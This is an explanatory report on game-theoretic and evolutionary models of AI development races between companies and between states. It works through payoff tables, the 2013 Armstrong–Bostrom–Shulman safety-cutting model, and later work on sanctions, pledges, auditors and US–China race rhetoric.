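# Game-Theoretic Models of the AGI Race and the Turn to US–China Race Rhetoric

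## The two meanings of an AI race

The term "AI race" refers to two different contests to build more capable artificial intelligence first. In one, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers, investment and prestige, and may give up some safety work to go faster. In the other, states compete for military and economic power, and many politicians in Washington hold that the United States must reach advanced AI before China does. Either race could exist without the other, and claims about them rest on different evidence and lead to different policies.

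Since 2013, researchers have studied AI races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A race model is a formal game in which rivals choose how much safety to give up for speed. The race argument is the political claim that one's own country must reach advanced AI before a rival does.

The rivals' goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar at the most competent humans and note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Politicians have begun to use that word more loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump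 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said after a September 2026 summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general. A frontier developer, also called a laboratory or lab, is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time.

### Companies that compete

The worry about companies is that competition could push even developers who aren't reckless to cut safety work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, explains how. A developer that is certain to be first will spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators make worthwhile. Once a rival is close, speed is worth more, and time spent on testing could go into development instead. If one company shortens its testing, it moves ahead of its rival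 in the expected order of finish, which gives the rival a reason to shorten its own. In this race to the bottom, the companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held if nobody had cut anything, but with riskier products. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented the first formal model of this idea.

The account assumes that coming first brings a real advantage, which may not be true. Companies that enter a market late can free-ride on the leader's research and act on better information about what customers want. Askell and colleagues grant this, and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which also benefit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries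 pay for much of the harm they cause. Whether AI developers face comparably strong pressure is an empirical question that no model can settle.

Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a company's actions cause others and that the company doesn't count when making decisions. Faulty brakes, for instance, can injure pedestrians who never bought the car. Externalities make a race to release unsafe AI systems different from ordinary competition, because part of the risk falls on bystanders. A price war hurts the firms that fight it but mostly helps everyone else.

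### States that compete

According to the race argument, a state that comes second might lose the ability to defend itself, whereas a company that comes second loses only market share. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) traces this argument to two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. The paper accepts both for the sake of argument but disputes that racing follows from them. The race argument has official backing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

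Competition between states also involves the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained, for example, that Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that such a fleet inevitably threatened any other state with a coast or overseas trade. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger in AI. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

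In practice the two contests mix. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on role-play exercises, describes races between companies, races between companies backed by states, and direct races between states. It found that in most games states competed by proxy, through funding, procurement or partnerships with companies.

The two meanings also mix in political argument, where people often cite the race between states as a reason not to regulate companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Others think the claim about states is factually wrong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the actual AGI race as one among companies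 based mostly in the United States. If so, a policy meant to beat China would mainly help American firms race each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Most disagreement about whether rivals could slow down is over which of two simple games describes the race. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful or to rush. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better.

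**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Solving a game like this means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so the only equilibrium is for both to rush. Each then gets 2, though each would get 3 if both were careful.

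The assurance game differs in a single payoff: rushing against a careful rival now brings 2 instead of 4. This payoff could be lower because of liability for accidents, customers who avoid unsafe products, or a company's fear that a hasty system would ruin it. Now A does best by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2) and by rushing if B rushes (2 against 1). The game has two equilibria, one in which both players are careful and one in which both rush, and both players prefer the careful one. Jervis illustrates the game with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if everyone stays to trap the stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others has good reason to go for the rabbit first. The game is also called the "stag hunt" or "trust dilemma".

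Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In either game, A's expected payoff from being careful is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. In the assurance game, A's payoff from rushing is 2 whatever B does, so A should be careful whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff from rushing is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. This is always 1 more than the payoff from being careful, so A would rush even if it were certain that B would be careful.

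The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 on any company that rushes would be enough, because being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. In the assurance game, the payoffs can stay as they are, but the players need evidence about each other, which could come from inspections or open reporting. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction between commitment, which changes a player's payoffs, and verification, which changes only each player's confidence in the other. The players need less confidence when the payoff from joint caution is higher. If that payoff were 10 instead of 3, A should be careful whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude by this reasoning that inspections under a treaty against superintelligence projects could work even if they were far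 from perfect.

Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not every change that solves the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. An official who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will get accurate reports that two companies are rushing, but the reports won't stop them. The opposite mistake leads people to dismiss an agreement that would have held. Katzke and Futerman suspect that advocates of a superintelligence race are making this second mistake.

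A government can change the payoffs of companies on its own territory through fines, liability law or licences, although companies can move abroad. No authority above the United States and China can do the same to them. Katzke and Futerman also don't think that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. That leaves verification, which is enough in a one-off game only if the game is one of assurance, so it matters a great deal for states which payoff table is correct.

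Companies can also escape the dilemma if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose the same two companies face the first table in every round, and once one has rushed, the other rushes in every later round. A company that rushes then gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it does better to stay careful if it expects more than one further round. A race with a finishing line has no later rounds. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, but they add that very rapid progress would make it more like a game played only once.

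Both tables simplify heavily. Real companies can be more or less careful, neglect safety without deciding to, and disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. The payoffs also include only the two companies' gains and losses, so they leave out externalities. Each company's payoff might be only 1 higher when both are careful than when both rush, while the benefit to everyone else is vastly larger.

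It is not obvious which game frontier developers are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did. That would be an assurance game. But the answers also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where each player also prefers joint caution to a joint rush. A harder test would be whether either company would hold back if it could rush unnoticed. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get, and a need for enforcement seems more like a prisoner's dilemma.

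The answer may depend on how dangerous the technology is. Economists describe such danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. A constant hazard rate of 2% a year leaves about an 82% chance of getting through a decade without disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when the hazard is low relative to profits, but when the hazard is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. They add in a footnote that the players might also be states.

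### From 2013 to 2026

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in October 2013. Talk of a race between states grew in 2017. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that China announced in July that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that Vladimir Putin said in September that the leader in AI would lead the world. In 2023 debate turned to regulating frontier developers, as an open letter in March called for a pause on giant AI experiments and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November. New economic models followed in 2026, from *Racing to Ruin* in July to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) in November. The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI that autumn, and in September they agreed to set up a safety channel. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI,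 according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This report covers the formal models first, then experiments, the conduct of developers, policy texts and measurements of the two countries.

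## The first formal model: why rivals cut safety

Armstrong and colleagues modeled the race to the bottom mathematically in an eight-page report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. From a few assumptions, they worked out how much safety rivals give up and when they give up none. They also found that teams can run greater risks when they know more about each other's abilities, a result they called surprising.

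### The rules of the game

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* reflects its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

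Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while team B has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, so B wins although A is more capable. The chance of disaster is 70%. It would have been 40% if A had won.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing, whether or not it hates the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model for companies and point out that a firm may be less bothered by losing if coming first brings only a modest advantage.

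The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. If μ is 1, that equals the whole gap in capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest, so a reckless weak team can beat a careful strong one. If μ is 10, it equals only a tenth of that gap, and capability mostly decides the race.

### When no team knows its own strength

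In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Because the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

To find *s*, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has a benefit and a cost:

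- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If it wins instead of a rival, its payoff goes from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, an improvement of *es*. The expected benefit is therefore ε × *es*/μ.
- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

Every team keeps cutting safety while the benefit exceeds the cost, and adds safety when the cost is larger. They stop where *es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ is at least *en*, the cost of cutting is at least as large as the benefit even at complete safety, so the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

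For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might get there in small steps, each responding to the other's last cut in safety, and calculating the best responses supports this. Against a completely careful rival, a team does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The rival's best response is then about 0.70, the first team's next is 0.62, and the steps shrink as both approach 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if neither had cut safety, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

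This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, since both teams would prefer joint caution but neither will keep to it alone. The dilemma depends on the value of μ, though. If μ is 2 instead of 1, the same two bitter rivals choose complete safety without any agreement.

### When teams know more

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It expects to win if every other team is weaker. The probability of this is (*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1). Weighing a small cut in safety as before gives the condition *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line *s* = *kx* satisfies this condition if *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). Stronger teams are therefore more careful, up to the maximum safety level of 1. A weak team can win only if all the others are even weaker, so it has little to lose by cutting safety.

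The overall risk depends on how capable the winner is likely to be. The highest of *n* capabilities averages *n*μ/(*n* + 1), that is, *n* times μ divided by *n* + 1. Dividing this by *en* − *e* + 1 gives the winner's average safety, so the chance of disaster is

1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1. Above that point some teams reach complete safety, and the risk becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*). The two expressions agree where they meet, at 1/(*n* + 1).

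When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its capability lead Δ over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by accepting a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *es* is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, or 1 (full safety) if Δ is greater than *e*, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

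The runner-up never wins in this version, but its choice of safety level affects the leader's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, calculate that the runner-up's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's. At maximum enmity the runner-up takes no precautions, which keeps the leader from being more careful. Since the gap between leader and runner-up averages μ/(*n* + 1), the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no greater than *e*. For larger μ, the chance is that expression plus (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*), because a lead beyond *e* adds no further safety.

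The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The table is useful for comparing one row or column with another, but its percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers, and the model's units of capability and safety do not correspond to anything in a laboratory's accounts.

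### What raises and lowers the risk

Giving capability more weight (a higher μ) makes the race safer in every version of the model. For two bitter rivals with private information, doubling μ cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 33%. Near μ = 0, where skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change μ much, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

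Lower enmity also makes the race safer, and they saw more room for action here. Rivals could build trust, share discoveries, merge projects or agree on common aims. Bova and colleagues extend the model to companies that pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, which has the same effect as lower enmity. With private information, however, two teams with μ = 1 still face a risk of disaster of about one in three as enmity approaches zero. A team that raised its own safety would lose to a less careful rival, so even a team that doesn't mind losing has a reason to take fewer precautions.

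Extra teams usually add risk. With no information, at enmity 1 and μ = 2, a third team raises the risk from 0% to 33%, and a fifth raises it to 60%. Extra teams can lower the risk when information is private and μ is high, because only weak teams then cut safety, and the strongest team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is a poor argument for splitting up laboratories, because at enmity 0.5 five teams become safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge.

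The finding about information attracted the most interest, but it is narrower than the report's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In the formulas, risk is always lowest when teams know neither, but public information is not always riskier than private. At maximum enmity, the two carry the same risk up to μ = 1, and public information is riskier beyond that. At any lower enmity, public information is safer than private when μ is small, as the fourth row of the table shows.

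The order depends on what it takes for a reckless team to win. With private information, every team has to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^*n* as μ grows. With public information, the runner-up only has to be close behind the leader, and that chance shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. Close finishes are therefore the main danger when capability matters a great deal.

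Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggested that teams might share what they know about their capabilities when μ and enmity are both low and keep it secret when either is higher, although secrecy could make it harder to build trust. In *A model of AI development*, an online discussion of the 2013 report, one commenter looked forward to citing it whenever people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, was too secretive. The forum encyclopedia entry *AI race* warns that the finding could do harm if it encouraged a culture of secrecy among rivals.

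The finding supports secrecy less than that commenter assumed. A laboratory can hide its capability from its rivals, but it still knows that capability itself. Secrecy therefore moves the race from public to private information, not to the safe condition in which no team knows even its own capability. For two teams with enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, this shift would raise the risk from 42% to 56%.

### How far the assumptions matter

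Armstrong and colleagues presented the model as a first sketch and listed possible refinements in a footnote, including uncertain information about capability and levels of enmity that differ between teams. They wrote in the 2016 abstract that the results point towards safer development only if they persist in more realistic models. Later researchers have tested several of the assumptions, and some results have held up better than others.

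In the original model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ a probability of winning, which for the first state is *e*^(*mk*₁)/(*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)). Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the scores. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the chance that the higher score wins approaches 100%, as in the original model.

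They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the cases they plot, this happens above about *m* = 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. When luck plays a large part in the race, cutting safety gains little even for close rivals, so the first effect is stronger. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information. The warning against openness thus depends on the race being highly decisive, which real research may not be, given its dead ends and lucky discoveries.

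Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, reasoning that a less careful team that built a disastrous AI first would by definition have won. This assumption suits a single decisive system, but works less well if several developers each run dangerous tests before anyone wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In a fully decisive race between two bitter rivals (μ = 1) with no information, counting both sides' safety equally lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

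*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* goes further by allowing any company's most advanced system to cause the catastrophe at any time. If each additional laboratory brings its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the paper's calibrated cases, consistent with the original finding about extra teams. In the same model, laboratories would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, which concerns knowing how capable a rival is rather than having its discoveries.

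The assumption that safety always reduces speed drew criticism early on. Bostrom included a version of the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and an online reading group discussed it in March 2015, in *Superintelligence 28*. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the paper by Askell and colleagues, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and valued it mainly for probing assumptions. He argued that customers might reward ethical companies and that an AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. One reader replied that even with such incentives, people who want to improve the outcome should still concentrate on the cases where incentives discourage safety.

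A similar exchange had already occurred in *A model of AI development*. One commenter objected that accidents and privacy breaches ruin reputations, and that modellers who leave this out can get whatever result they want. Another replied that reputation restrains some bad actors but not all, and that organisations can protect their image by hiding what went wrong, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl.

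The model allows for a mild form of the objection. If customers' approval made up for half the speed a team loses by taking precautions, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and the risk for two bitter rivals with no information would fall from 50% to zero. It does not allow for the stronger claim that precautions make a team faster overall, in which case teams would take every precaution and there would be no race to the bottom to explain. The 2013 discussion also raised the possibility that a company might wrongly believe a separate safety team had the risk under control. That could increase the danger, but the model leaves it out by assuming that every team knows exactly how safe it is.

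The teams also differ only in capability, which is assigned at random, and they choose their safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. In its model, two unequal states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or one state is hopelessly behind, the laggard waits, and the risk is lower than in a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a closer race is never safer when information is public. The 2013 finding about enmity still holds in the newer model, where greater enmity raises the risk if it has any effect.

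Because each team chooses only once, rivals also can't respond to what they see each other do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call the 2013 model static. In their own model, companies watch each other, and quick detection can help rivals stop. One commenter in the 2013 discussion had wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each team's decisions would reveal something about how it judged the risks. The commenter also loosely compared the race to a bank run, in which customers leave their money in the bank as long as they expect others to do the same. Such a race would have two equilibria, one careful and one reckless, like the assurance game. In the 2013 model without information, identical teams can settle on only one level of safety, the one at which gains and losses balance.

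## Evolutionary models: when unsafe development spreads

The teams in the 2013 model work out their best responses to each other. Real companies may simply do what seems to be working for their competitors, and evolutionary game theory models that possibility. Its players try out strategies, compare results and copy whoever is doing better, so a strategy can spread even if nobody has worked out that it is best. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used this method in *To regulate or not* to study a race for AI supremacy. They found that in a short race, competition produces too little safety only when the risk of disaster lies within a certain range. Han has since extended the game with various co-authors.

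### How the game works

Two developers race to complete *W* steps of work. In each round, each chooses to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves forward by one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves forward by *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The developers also split a small income *b* in each round, in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize *B*, and they share it if they finish together.

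A developer that is unsafe in every round loses everything with probability *p*. If it is unsafe in only half the rounds, the probability is *p*/2. In each round, its unsafe work may also be discovered, in which case it loses that round's income.

Developers in the model follow one of three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

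A typical simulation has 100 developers, who race in pairs. Occasionally, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the other's payoff minus its own and β is how strongly that difference affects copying. If β is 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 more, the chance of copying is about 73%. Developers also sometimes switch strategies at random, which lets new strategies appear. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates in the long run.

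### Three zones of risk

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers then earn 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn 75(1 − *p*) each per round, where 1 − *p* is the probability that they keep the prize. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150(1 − *p*) per round. The table leaves out the small amounts *b* and *c*.

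| Payoff per round | *p* = 20% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 70% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Safe, average if half of rivals are safe | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Unsafe, average if half of rivals are safe | 90 | 45 | 33.8 | 11.3 |

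Developers as a group do better by being safe if 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), or in general if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safety spreads by imitation if it earns more than unsafe behaviour in an evenly mixed population, which happens when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. That total is three times the half prize a safe developer can win against the same two rivals.

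When *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is better for the developers as a group. Above 78%, the same is true of safe development. In between, unsafe development spreads although the group would do better if everyone were safe.

Up to a risk of 67%, this middle zone is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, it is an assurance game, because a developer facing a safe rival does better by also being safe (at 70% risk, the payoff is 50 rather than 45). Two developers who trusted each other could then both stay safe. Developers who imitate others still drift towards unsafe behaviour, because it has a higher average payoff across the population.

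Conditional safety can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it does not help in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe developer reacts, its unsafe rival is half a step ahead, which is enough to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a strategy that starts out unsafe and then copies the rival. In its model, always being unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10%, the new strategy dominates at 60%, and conditional safety wins only at 90%. The paper also tests a version of the game on people.

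The effect of regulation depends on the zone. At a risk of 60%, a rule that made every developer act safely would raise each one's payoff from 30 to 50. At 90% it would change nothing, because developers already act safely. At 20% it would lower the payoff from 60 to 50, which Han and his co-authors call over-regulation. A regulator therefore needs to know the risk, but a new technology's risks are hard to judge until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to control.

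The low-risk zone depends on how the model counts benefits. Because payoffs are averaged per round, a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts as 1.5 times as large. If the model added up payoffs over the whole race, unsafe development would bring the group no gain, and the middle zone would run from zero to 67%, whatever the value of *s*. Counting speed as a benefit is reasonable if it brings people large gains from AI sooner. But the warning about over-regulation depends on that judgement as much as on anything the model shows about races.

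In this model, *p* is the chance that a developer loses its own winnings, so the 33% threshold does not mean that society should accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. The thresholds rise with the speed advantage, which nobody has measured. They are 9% and 70% if unsafe developers are 1.1 times as fast as safe ones, and 67% and 89% if they are three times as fast.

Extra competitors widen the middle zone. With five developers in each race, the lower threshold stays at 33% but the upper one rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who beats all the safe ones. This agrees with the 2013 model, in which extra teams usually add risk.

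In a very long race the problem can reverse, because the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more. With *b* at 4 and *c* at 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*) each, assuming that unsafe work is never detected. Unsafe development is then better for the group when the risk is below 50%, but conditional safety spreads once the risk exceeds 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators might sometimes need to encourage risk-taking.

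This conclusion looks fragile. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one acts unsafely in every round after the first, yet the payoff formula assigns it no risk of disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only when that risk exceeded 50%, and the model would show no excess of caution to correct.

### Sanctions, rewards and unequal developers

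*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can change their rivals' speed. Punishers slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Rewarders speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some speed in the process.

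In the middle zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do. It can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target, and if it is strong enough to stop both, safe behaviour has the advantage throughout the zone. At low risk, however, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little suppresses risk-taking that would have left the group better off.

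Rewards avoid this problem because developers who give them don't last. Safe developers who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, and when the risk is low, unsafe developers then displace these free riders. Rewards beat punishment in the middle zone only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

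In these versions, any developer can race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where each developer has four neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour became less common in the middle zone, though it did not disappear. Making the best-connected developers permanently safe reduced unsafe behaviour further. This had less effect when risk was low, as most other developers then behaved as before.

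Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators could focus on a few influential companies. They also suggest easing the race by making networks more unequal, but the evidence for this is weaker. Hubs earn more in total because they take part in more races, so other developers are more likely to copy them. When the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the results looked much like those for equal developers. The benefit of inequality therefore depends on whether companies copy the rival with the highest total profit or the one with the highest profit per market.

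### Pledges and auditors

When risk is low, sanctions do harm because they fall on every unsafe developer. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead considers sanctions only for developers who break a promise. Before the race, each developer can pledge to be safe in every round, and the pledge takes effect if both agree to it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. A developer that never pledged can be unsafe without penalty.

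At low risk, developers who refuse to pledge and are openly unsafe take over, which is the better outcome for the group. In the lower part of the middle zone, the winning strategy is to pledge, punish cheats and be unsafe towards anyone who won't pledge. Refusing to pledge then brings no speed advantage, and two developers who pledge get the higher payoff from joint safety. At higher risks, most developers are safe without pledging. The arrangement works in every zone, so nobody has to know in advance how large the risk is.

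The mechanism in this model is a public promise backed by a penalty, and it requires breaches to be visible and penalties to hurt. When punishment was inefficient, some developers in the simulations pledged and then cheated.

Someone also has to detect unsafe work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a proposal under which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private auditors. An auditor can invest in good detection methods and lose 1 per company before any government payment, or do almost nothing and break even. Companies see the auditor's choice before deciding how safe to be.

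Suppose the government pays auditors 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Companies behave well when they face a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested in auditing well. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Suppose instead that the government pays every auditor 1.2 but takes it back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. A good auditor whose companies behave well then earns 0.2, while one that doesn't invest and whose companies are unsafe earns nothing.

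In the simulations, the second scheme led many but not all auditors in the middle zone to invest. It also requires the government to find the unsafe companies that the auditors missed, which is hard.

Other evolutionary models include the public. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) argues that regulation works only if users are discerning. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), press coverage of misconduct can push developers towards safety by damaging their reputations. This fails if the coverage is unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

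### Who bears the risk

In the basic game, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, defend this focus on the developer by arguing that many of the most severe risks may fall first on an AI system's developers and immediate users. But the game leaves out harm to users, and harm that reaches developers first may still spread to everyone else.

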